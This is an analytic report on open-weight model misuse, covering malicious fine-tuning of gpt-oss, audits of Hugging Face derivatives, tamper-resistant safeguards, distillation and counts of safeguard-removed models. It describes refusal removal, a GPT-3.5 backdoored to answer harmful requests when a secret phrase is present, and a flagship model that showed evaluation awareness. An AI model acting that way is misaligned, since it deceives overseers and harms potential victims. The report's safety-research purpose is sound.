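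The extra training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. Its gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

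Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many, but on a live network, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one rival already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. The clearest exception was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which gpt-oss beat all three with or without the extra training. OpenAI drew on these results to conclude that release would add little to the existing risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and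 found that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

This was a much better test than counting how often the published version refused requests. If a team with OpenAI's skills, tools and money couldn't push the model past the threshold, less capable attackers probably couldn't either, at least at first. The result put a rough upper limit on what any derivative of gpt-oss could do in these two fields at the time of release.

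The study's weaknesses bias its results in different directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same malicious training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it does not undermine the conclusion that releasing it added little.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who had found a way around its safeguards, but nobody outside OpenAI could download that version. If o3's safeguards worked well, most attackers could get much less help from o3 than the tested version gave, and an unguarded gpt-oss added more to what they could do than the comparison suggests.

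The limit may also be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only simple tools and didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would find hardest.

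Even a perfect upper limit on what modified copies can do would go out of date. Someone who saved gpt-oss in August 2025 can now connect it to better software, or train it on larger datasets or on answers from newer models. OpenAI could test only the methods it had at the time. The result also doesn't apply to later open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High capability.

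### An audit of published fine-tunes

Most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to make it dangerous. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared original models with versions of them that people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and posted on Hugging Face.

In January 2026, Han and Takahashi ranked small base models, with one to two billion weights, by their number of derivatives. The four they chose had 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters between them. A keyword search of the models' descriptions reduced these to 1,298. A language model then checked whether each description stated the derivative's purpose, training method, data and safety measures. Han and Takahashi picked by hand from the better-documented ones, looking for variety, and ended up with nine Llama models and five Qwen models, including the original in each family.

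The sample is small and far from random. It favours well-documented models and deliberately includes some that their makers intended to be unsafe. Han and Takahashi say that their averages describe the sample and should not be read as a rate for all published fine-tunes.

They tested the models on 15 public question sets and gave separate scores out of 100 for resisting harmful requests (safety), resisting requests for help with hacking, avoiding needless refusals, and general ability. The table shows how many points each model lost on the first two compared with the original. A negative number means it scored better. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good results.

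| Family | Purpose | Method | Safety points lost | Hacking points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Raw model, before instruction training | None | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama | Conversation, using content-safety data | Supervised and preference | 14.2 | 29.9 |
| Llama | Calling software functions | Supervised | 5.7 | −4.3 |
| Llama | Writing code | Supervised, via an adapter | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama | Assessing cyber threats | Supervised | 2.0 | −16.2 |
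| Llama | Removing refusals | Direct edit of weights | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Llama | Calling functions, with safety training | Supervised | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama | Reasoning through instructions | Supervised | −6.2 | −11.6 |
| Qwen | Writing code | Supervised, via an adapter | 13.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen | Following instructions, using harmful data | Supervised | 2.7 | −2.9 |
| Qwen | Screening content | Supervised and reinforcement | −0.5 | 4.3 |
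| Qwen | Using software tools | Reinforcement | −18.5 | −8.2 |

The Llama models lost an average of 4.9 safety points, but that average includes the raw model from which Meta made the safer, instruction-following version. The raw model isn't a fine-tune of that version. Without the raw model, the average loss is 3.1 points on safety and only 0.6 on hacking. Most of the remaining safety loss comes from the conversation model.

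The Qwen derivatives lost no safety on average. Their main change was that they needlessly refused more harmless requests, which lost them an average of 20 points on a separate score. The tool-using model gained the most safety but lost almost 30 points on that score. Scoring needless refusals separately matters because a model that refuses more of everything will look safer on a test of harmful requests.

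Among the tasks, coding comes closest to showing a pattern. Both coding models in the table lost safety, as did two in supplementary groups of larger models, by 13.3 and 4.1 points, but four models are too few to establish a rule. The effect of training method is even harder to judge because each method appears with different tasks and data. Supervised training alone produced changes from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 6.2.

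A model's stated purpose was also a poor guide to how many points it lost. The conversation model trained on content-safety data lost 14 points, while the copy that someone had altered specifically to stop refusing lost only 1.9. That 1.9-point loss is hard to reconcile with the Safety Gap Toolkit, in which deliberately modifying the same base model raised compliance on biology questions from 2 per cent to more than half.

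Two things may explain the difference. The original Llama model scored only 55.8 out of 100 for safety on Han and Takahashi's tests, some of which use prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals, so its score had less room to fall. The grading was also unreliable. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, but in a check of about 276,000 answers, all three agreed on only 22 per cent, and agreement between any two ranged from 36 to 54 per cent. Among the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, a copy designed not to refuse scored nearly four points safer than its original. Han and Takahashi treat the point differences as evidence of direction but consider their sizes uncertain, which seems the most the data can support.

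The audit still qualifies the 2023 finding, because some ordinary fine-tunes lose a great deal of safety while others lose little or none. A business choosing one has to test it to find out. Han and Takahashi also offer such businesses a small add-on that strengthens refusals, though someone who wants a model without refusals will leave it off. The add-on raised the Llama derivatives' average safety score by 8.5 points, more than they had lost, but made needless refusals slightly worse.

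### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Developers would worry less about derivatives if a model's safeguards survived further training. A developer can try to achieve this through tamper-resistant training, which involves simulating efforts to undo the safeguards and adjusting the weights until those efforts fail. A related method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material.

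The inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier review, note that when other researchers test the defences, the best last only several hundred steps. They also tested five hardened versions of one Llama model, using the inventors' released weights, and all five failed. The UK AI Security Institute puts the effort even lower, at dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes.

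Part of the problem is that inventors test their defences against the attacks they thought of, and a defence that holds against those may fail against a slightly different one. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and attack, because a real attacker can keep trying until something works. A deeper problem is that safety training added at the end seems to suppress a model's knowledge without erasing it, so later training can bring that knowledge back quickly.

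The alternative is to stop the model from learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some models on all the text and others on a version with documents about biological threats filtered out.

The filter worked in two stages. Software first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, and more than 90 per cent of documents passed without further checks. The researchers then used a small language model to select which of the flagged documents to remove. In a stricter version, they skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The two-stage filter increased the computation needed for training by less than 1 per cent. It misclassifies some documents,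 and the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after training. An attacker would have to find that much suitable text, over 200 million words by the usual rule of thumb, and pay for the training, whereas someone removing refusals needs very little text or training.

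However, filtering has a serious weakness, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped with this, so the two defences complement each other. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who combined further training with supplied documents.

It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to flagship models. The models tested were small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half the questions correctly on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. A much larger model might infer some of the missing material from the ordinary science still in its training data. Qi and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2023, that models can generalise to harmful behaviour even from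 well-chosen data.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that filtering training data is not enough to establish that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. The company filtered hazardous biology text from the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Half the data may still be enough for a model to learn the subject. The two studies also used different models and tests, so they do not directly contradict each other.

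Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, one of the main things customers want. Filtering also doesn't reduce the risk from models that developers have already released without it.

The UK AI Security Institute still considers filtering one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, along with audits in which testers can fully access and modify the model. Some of its staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so its endorsement isn't independent. The institute notes that several large developers say they filter some harmful content, but that outsiders don't know how they do it or how well it works.

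### From modified models to real misuse

In all these experiments, skilled researchers play the attacker. The results show a good deal about what is possible and cheap, but real attackers have different skills and aims. Attackers with the expertise for OpenAI's kind of training may have little need for the model it produces.

No one tried to carry out a harmful plan using the answers, either. Qi and colleagues say they judged whether content was inappropriate, but did not assess how realistic or practical it was or how much harm it could do. Hossain and colleagues' score rewards answers for being specific and convincing, but convincing instructions can still be wrong. A novice may not notice the mistake, and an expert who does probably needed less help.

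Some modified models look dangerous only because of how researchers score them. Hossain and colleagues found that without their limit on how much ability a model could lose, they could produce models that scored very high for harmfulness but might have been too damaged to give much practical help. Researchers who counted published copies by measuring only willingness to comply with harmful requests would class such a model as a serious threat.

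Tests can also miss a dangerous model. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave well unless a request contained a secret phrase. It gave answers graded most harmful to 4.2 per cent of harmful requests in an ordinary test, and to 63.3 per cent when the phrase was present. A repository or regulator that ran the ordinary test would have passed it. The experiment shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are among published models.

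In the worked example's terms, laboratory modification provides some evidence about e, a derivative's effectiveness, but none about d, the share of blocked attempts that move to a derivative. Stripping the refusals from an open-weight model would be just as easy if no flagship had safeguards, so the ease of doing it isn't evidence that anyone tried it because of safeguards.

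## Experiments and allegations about distilled models

A fine-tuned copy starts with its parent's weights and therefore its refusals, whereas a distilled model learns its teacher's behavior only from the examples its maker collects, which may include no refusals.

### How skill passes from teacher to student

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, so it also learns which other tokens were nearly as likely. This method requires access to those probabilities, so a developer normally has to own the teacher or have its weights.

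A rival who can only send questions to a closed model has to use a cruder method, collecting the teacher's written answers and training the student to predict them, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, gives a small example from a November 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

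For each example, software gives the student the question and the answer so far, then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable. If the answer works through an equation, the student is trained on every step, and after enough varied examples it can apply the same steps to new equations. This is why the teacher's written-out reasoning is so valuable and why companies often hide it. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that such datasets have held around a million prompts and would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

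The copying usually comes early in a model's training, and the developer still has a lot of work to do afterward, including reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts at tasks. A better teacher also doesn't always make a better student. Lambert says the most useful teacher is often a smaller, surprising model, and that some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse.

None of this teaches the student to refuse harmful requests. A worked equation doesn't show it what to do when someone asks for malware. Its response will depend on its earlier training and any safety training its maker adds afterwards. Training only on helpful answers may also weaken its existing tendency to refuse, as Qi and colleagues found with ordinary fine-tuning.

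A developer who wants a distilled model to refuse some requests can prompt the teacher model for examples of refusals. According to Anthropic's list, quoted by Lambert, DeepSeek sought reasoning from Claude but also "censorship-safe alternatives to policy sensitive queries". If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was using distillation to teach its model a kind of caution, but not the safeguards that Anthropic worries will be lost in distillation.

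### Comparisons of students with their originals

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety, security and privacy of 121 models. It compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. It also tested versions from Cogito, a family of models made with a different distillation method called IDA.

The most striking result was that Llama's "adversarial robustness" score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100 after R1 distillation. Qwen's score also fell heavily. IDA lowered Llama's score moderately and raised Qwen's. R1 scored 67.2, so the students did not inherit the weakness from their teacher.

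The test measures how well models do tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another, after someone has altered the wording to mislead them. It doesn't measure refusals, so a model could fail it and still refuse to help build a weapon. The student's score of 2.6 is far below what guessing would normally earn on questions with two or three possible answers. The misleading wording may explain part of that, but the student may also have often failed to give a usable answer.

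Deniz and colleagues blame the method of distillation. The R1 students trained only on text the teacher had written, which is called off-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and training corrects it along the way using the teacher's probabilities. Deniz and colleagues argue that without this correction, the students overfitted to the teacher's exact wording and became brittle.

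As a check, the researchers compared each student's internal activity with its original model's on 50 misleading prompts, using a measure on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The R1 students scored 0.09 and 0.07, and the IDA students scored 0.83 and 0.53. This confirms that R1 distillation changed the models much more than IDA did, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the two methods may also have differed in their data and other parts of training.

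*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether refusals can survive distillation. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a small model. Its makers had built safety into its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They had rewritten risky web pages as safer ones and turned the worst into refusals or educational articles. The main student, SmolLM2-1.7B, was the same size but had ordinary pretraining.

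Shang and colleagues used on-policy distillation with prompts drawn from that safety material. At each token, the training penalised the student for differing from the teacher by

D = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two openings are possible after a harmful request. The student gives a refusal 10 per cent and an answer 90 per cent, and the teacher gives the reverse. The penalty is 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. If the student moves to an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the penalty falls to 0.04. The student learns to refuse because the prompts include situations where the teacher would.

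The researchers gave this student and an undistilled twin the same ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned both on school mathematics problems. After the fine-tuning, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose by 5.00 percentage points in the distilled student and by 11.58 in its twin. The student also averaged 48.20 per cent on three tests of general ability, against 27.42 for the teacher, so it gained more durable refusals without the teacher's low ability. The method also improved two larger Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights.

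This is good evidence that distillation can pass on safeguards when a developer intends it to. But all these models are very small by current standards, and training on mathematics is a much weaker test of safeguards than a deliberate attempt to remove refusals. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, which a rival querying a closed flagship model doesn't have. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which off-policy distillation, the kind available to such a rival, produced a student less safe than its teacher.

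### Muse Glimmer

A company that distils its own flagship has the best chance of keeping the safeguards, because it has full access to the teacher and can test both models. In August 2026, Meta distilled its closed flagship, Muse Spark, into Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights. According to Meta's account of the training, which IT-Online reprinted, Glimmer learned from Spark's outputs through "logit distillation", the richer method that uses probabilities.

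Glimmer is much weaker overall than Muse Spark 1.2. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives them 35 and 57, respectively, on an index of general ability. But Glimmer's smallest version is a file of about 17 gigabytes that fits on a high-end home graphics card, where none of Meta's hosted safeguards apply.

Meta's model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, says Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under the company's safety framework because it is generally less capable than Spark. Meta nevertheless assessed it "as a matter of prudence" and rated its risk moderate or lower in three areas. The company tested Glimmer for chemical and biological risk. It inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same rating.

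The biology scores can be compared with the teacher's, which appear in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. MBCT, HPCT and VCT are biology tests, and VCT covers virology. WMDP is the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that the Safety Gap Toolkit also used. Gemma4-31B is an open-weight Google model of similar size to Glimmer, and Kimi K3 is a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

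| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 54.4% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| HPCT | 55.7% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| VCT | 49.7% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| WMDP (biology) | 88.4% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 89.1% |

Glimmer kept nearly all of its teacher's score on WMDP but lost about a quarter on MBCT and VCT. Distillation into a small model seems to have preserved multiple-choice knowledge better than some of the harder skills. A test of knowledge alone would therefore make this derivative look almost as dangerous as its teacher.

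Meta argues that Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it is roughly level with other models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight models. The comparison with Kimi K3 is of little relevance to someone with one home computer, who could not run a model that big. The comparison with Gemma is fairer, and Gemma beats Glimmer on three of the four tests in the table. Glimmer beats Gemma on another test, about laboratory protocols, by 80.2 to 75.8 per cent. On this evidence Glimmer's marginal risk in biology looks small, though the earlier objection still applies that the baseline for such comparisons keeps changing.

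The inferred ratings are weaker. It is reasonable to infer that a less capable student poses less risk if the teacher was rated on its raw ability. But Meta rated Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant of the flagship, as moderate or lower risk partly because of its mitigations, and the rating described the model "when deployed within Meta AI". If the ratings for Muse Spark 1.0 relied on similar protection, they don't carry over to a model that anyone can download. The card also doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, which would have tested this directly.

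Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* also describes testing of the flagship by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed, meaning that the model often showed signs of recognising a test. Glimmer's card reports no outside safety testing. The safety scores in its main table cover privacy and instructions hidden in material the model reads, not how often it helps with harmful requests.

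Meta trained Glimmer separately on examples of safe behaviour and penalised policy breaches during reinforcement learning, rather than relying on distillation to carry over Spark's refusals. It also advises deployers to add further guardrails. The licence lets people alter the model, and the model card lists generating training data for other models among Glimmer's intended uses, so other models may well be distilled from it.

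### The accusations against Chinese developers

Meta announced Glimmer's parentage, but the origins of several leading Chinese models are harder to establish. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

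The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had drawn on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They say the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that the government could be aware of the activity without directing it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the companies answered requests for comment.

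Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. Alibaba researchers wrote in an April 2025 paper that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers prove that some Chinese developers train on American outputs, but not that the companies ran covert campaigns through fake accounts. The evidence for those campaigns comes from American companies and agencies, which can see account records and intelligence that outsiders can't, but also have commercial or political reasons to make the accusation.

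Some details in the advisory are also questionable. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after R1. Later versions of V3 could have used them, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are reasons not to treat every entry as established.

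Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. They are right that the technique is standard. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in the later training of that year's frontier models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the US administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal and objects to large campaigns that use fraudulent accounts or break companies' terms.

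### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert, who has worked on the open model Olmo 3, sides with the second view. He considers the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek too few to matter much. He estimates that the 3.4 million attributed to Moonshot and the 13 million attributed to MiniMax together came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for Olmo 3. He accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model but doubts that it was crucial.

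His main reason is the growing role of reinforcement learning, in which a student model has to learn from its own attempts. The developer must pay for that computing however much it has copied. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, makes the same argument from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. He says that developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the large gains in ability come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

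The sources disagree most sharply about Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had any likely effect on it, which contradicts the advisory. He bases this on release dates and his knowledge of how training works, but he has no access to account records, so the agencies could know something he doesn't. Even if Moonshot did collect Fable 5 data, that data may not be why K3 performs well. Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who doubts that K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". Ball's view is somewhat more credible because his employer is one of the alleged victims. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, reached the same conclusion in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

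These sceptics deny that distillation is the whole explanation, but they don't deny that it happened. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled", and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that theft is part of the reason for China's rapid progress. That is compatible with what Lambert says.

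Better defences against distillation may eventually help show how much these companies depend on it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, expects that distilled models' abilities will not hold up as detection improves. If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, cutting it off should slow them sharply. But tighter limits on chips would also slow them, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

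The advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

Reuters reports that, according to a former Alibaba engineer, distillation appealed to teams short of computing power because they could reuse the result of one expensive query. It also reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they don't direct companies to distil American models. Chip controls and the price of computing explain this behaviour better than a desire to evade safeguards against misuse, such as a flagship's refusal to discuss weapons.

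If the allegations are true, the accused companies' models also offer a rough test of Anthropic's prediction that illicit distillation loses safeguards. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.4 out of 100 for safe responses, close to Claude 4.5's 97.0. R1 was much less resistant to prompts designed to get round refusals, scoring 51.8 against Claude's 98.5. But GPT-4o, one of the models R1 was allegedly distilled from, scored 51.4. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 for resistance and 85.6 for safe responses.

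These models do refuse, and they more likely learned to from their makers' own safety training than from American models. Anthropic's prediction therefore does not hold as a general rule for models as published. But R1 and Qwen3.5 are open-weight, so other people can still remove the refusals, and could do so even if neither company had ever queried Claude.

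## Counts of modified models on public repositories

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model is cheap, and public repositories give some idea of how many people do it and publish the result. Hugging Face, the main repository, nearly doubled its collection in 2025 to more than two million public models (Hugging Face, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, 2026). By 26 November 2026 it held 3,273,389 models, all of which Düzgün scanned for malicious files (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

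### The growth of model families

Many of these models derive from a few popular families. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. In the first seven months of the year, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives were added each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, Fortune (2026) reports. The two companies probably define derivatives differently or count models on different sites.

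Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that only 7 per cent of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original.

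Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence changed in 15 per cent of roughly 320,000 parent-and-child pairs, usually to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms. The most common replacements for it were standard open-source licences with no such conditions. Replacing the licence may breach its terms, and someone who downloads the derivative may never learn that the restrictions existed.

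### Searching by keyword

Most derivatives are ordinary adaptations. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tried to count the ones that people had altered to refuse less, using a program to search the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". As of 9 September 2025, the count was 8,608 repositories (pages of files that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, excluding image generators and other models that don't write text. The total probably includes models that nobody tried to make more compliant, because some of the search terms are broad. For example, a developer can train a model for role-play without changing what it refuses.

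Sokhansanj then put 50 harmful requests to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. The requests covered subjects such as fraud, disinformation and breaches of Chinese or European rules. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent, counting partial answers as compliance. GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7 per cent of the time.

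Unaltered models almost never gave harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing scam, while altered ones did so more than three-quarters of the time. Compliance increased least for requests for biased or stereotyped content. Model size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as others with 70 billion.

Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models and aimed to cover many families, so the average of 80.0 per cent is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, let alone for the models people download most. The five unaltered models did not include a matching original for each of the 20 modified ones, so the comparison between the two averages was not a before-and-after test.

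One of those five, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, complied with 39 per cent of the requests, although nobody had set out to remove its refusals. None of the other four exceeded 18 per cent, and without the distilled model the average for the unaltered models would be about 14 per cent. One model is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the concern that distillation can accidentally weaken refusals.

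Sokhansanj also argues that removing safeguards doesn't have to reduce a model's capability. The main evidence from these tests is that only about 3 per cent of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense. This is weaker evidence than the capability tests in the Safety Gap Toolkit.

Most of the models were small. The most common size was about 8 billion weights, in a file of about 16 gigabytes that a mid-range home graphics card can handle. The typical published copy is therefore far less capable than a flagship model.

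### Tracing family links

A keyword search misses any model whose maker doesn't advertise what it does. Testing every model would find these, but Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them one at a time, at ten minutes each, would take more than 13 years. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore inferred what a model was like from related models.

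The researchers built a map in which each point is a model or dataset and each line connects one to another that was made from it. They labelled 1,218 models as lacking safeguards, and labelled 171 datasets by whether they contained harmful material or had their examples of refusal removed. Software then inferred labels for the rest from their descriptions and family links. For example, if a model's description didn't mention safety, but its maker had started from a parent without safeguards and trained it on harmful answers, the software would conclude that the model probably lacked safeguards too.

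The method labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models on the map, about two-thirds, as lacking safeguards. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 of these and found that all of them lacked safeguards. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3.5 per cent, and the check did not measure how many models without safeguards the method missed. The map covered only a small part of Hugging Face, so the two-thirds share can't be assumed to apply to the whole site.

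Lin and colleagues' total is broader than the number of models whose safeguards were removed, because they also counted models that never had any. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original model that its developer released without any moderation.

Researchers found that a third of the models had spread from Hugging Face to at least one of five other hosting sites, which makes it harder for any single site to take a model out of circulation.

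### Originals and repackaged copies

When someone publishes a model with its safeguards removed, others often compress it into formats that suit different computers and post each version separately. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tried to separate the originals from these copies. Its researchers searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through the accounts of 15 prolific publishers. They found 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted.

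GPT-5 filtered out 30 per cent of the candidates as irrelevant. The rest included 12,360 repositories from between January 2024 and early March 2026: 3,471 original safeguard-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing safeguards. No human checked the sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

The originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one publisher's 192 originals, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about two.

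10a Labs argues that takedowns are ineffective because removing an original leaves its copies in place on other accounts and sites. Most of the 1,055 accounts that published originals (61 per cent) published only one, but three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of those three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, although 10a Labs says that copies remain elsewhere. Action against a few large accounts would probably make these models less convenient to get, but not unavailable.

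Publishers released about 89 originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs attributes the increase mainly to a new tool that automated the modification process, which had required some knowledge of how models function internally.

### Why the counts do not form a trend

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models under the label "abliterated" in spring 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models outnumbered those altered by other methods. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published in Transformer, reported more than 6,500 models under three labels in July 2026.

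| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | Models with one label | About 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models inferred to lack safeguards, including some that never had them | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text-model repositories matching any of 18 terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original safeguard-removed models | 3,471 |
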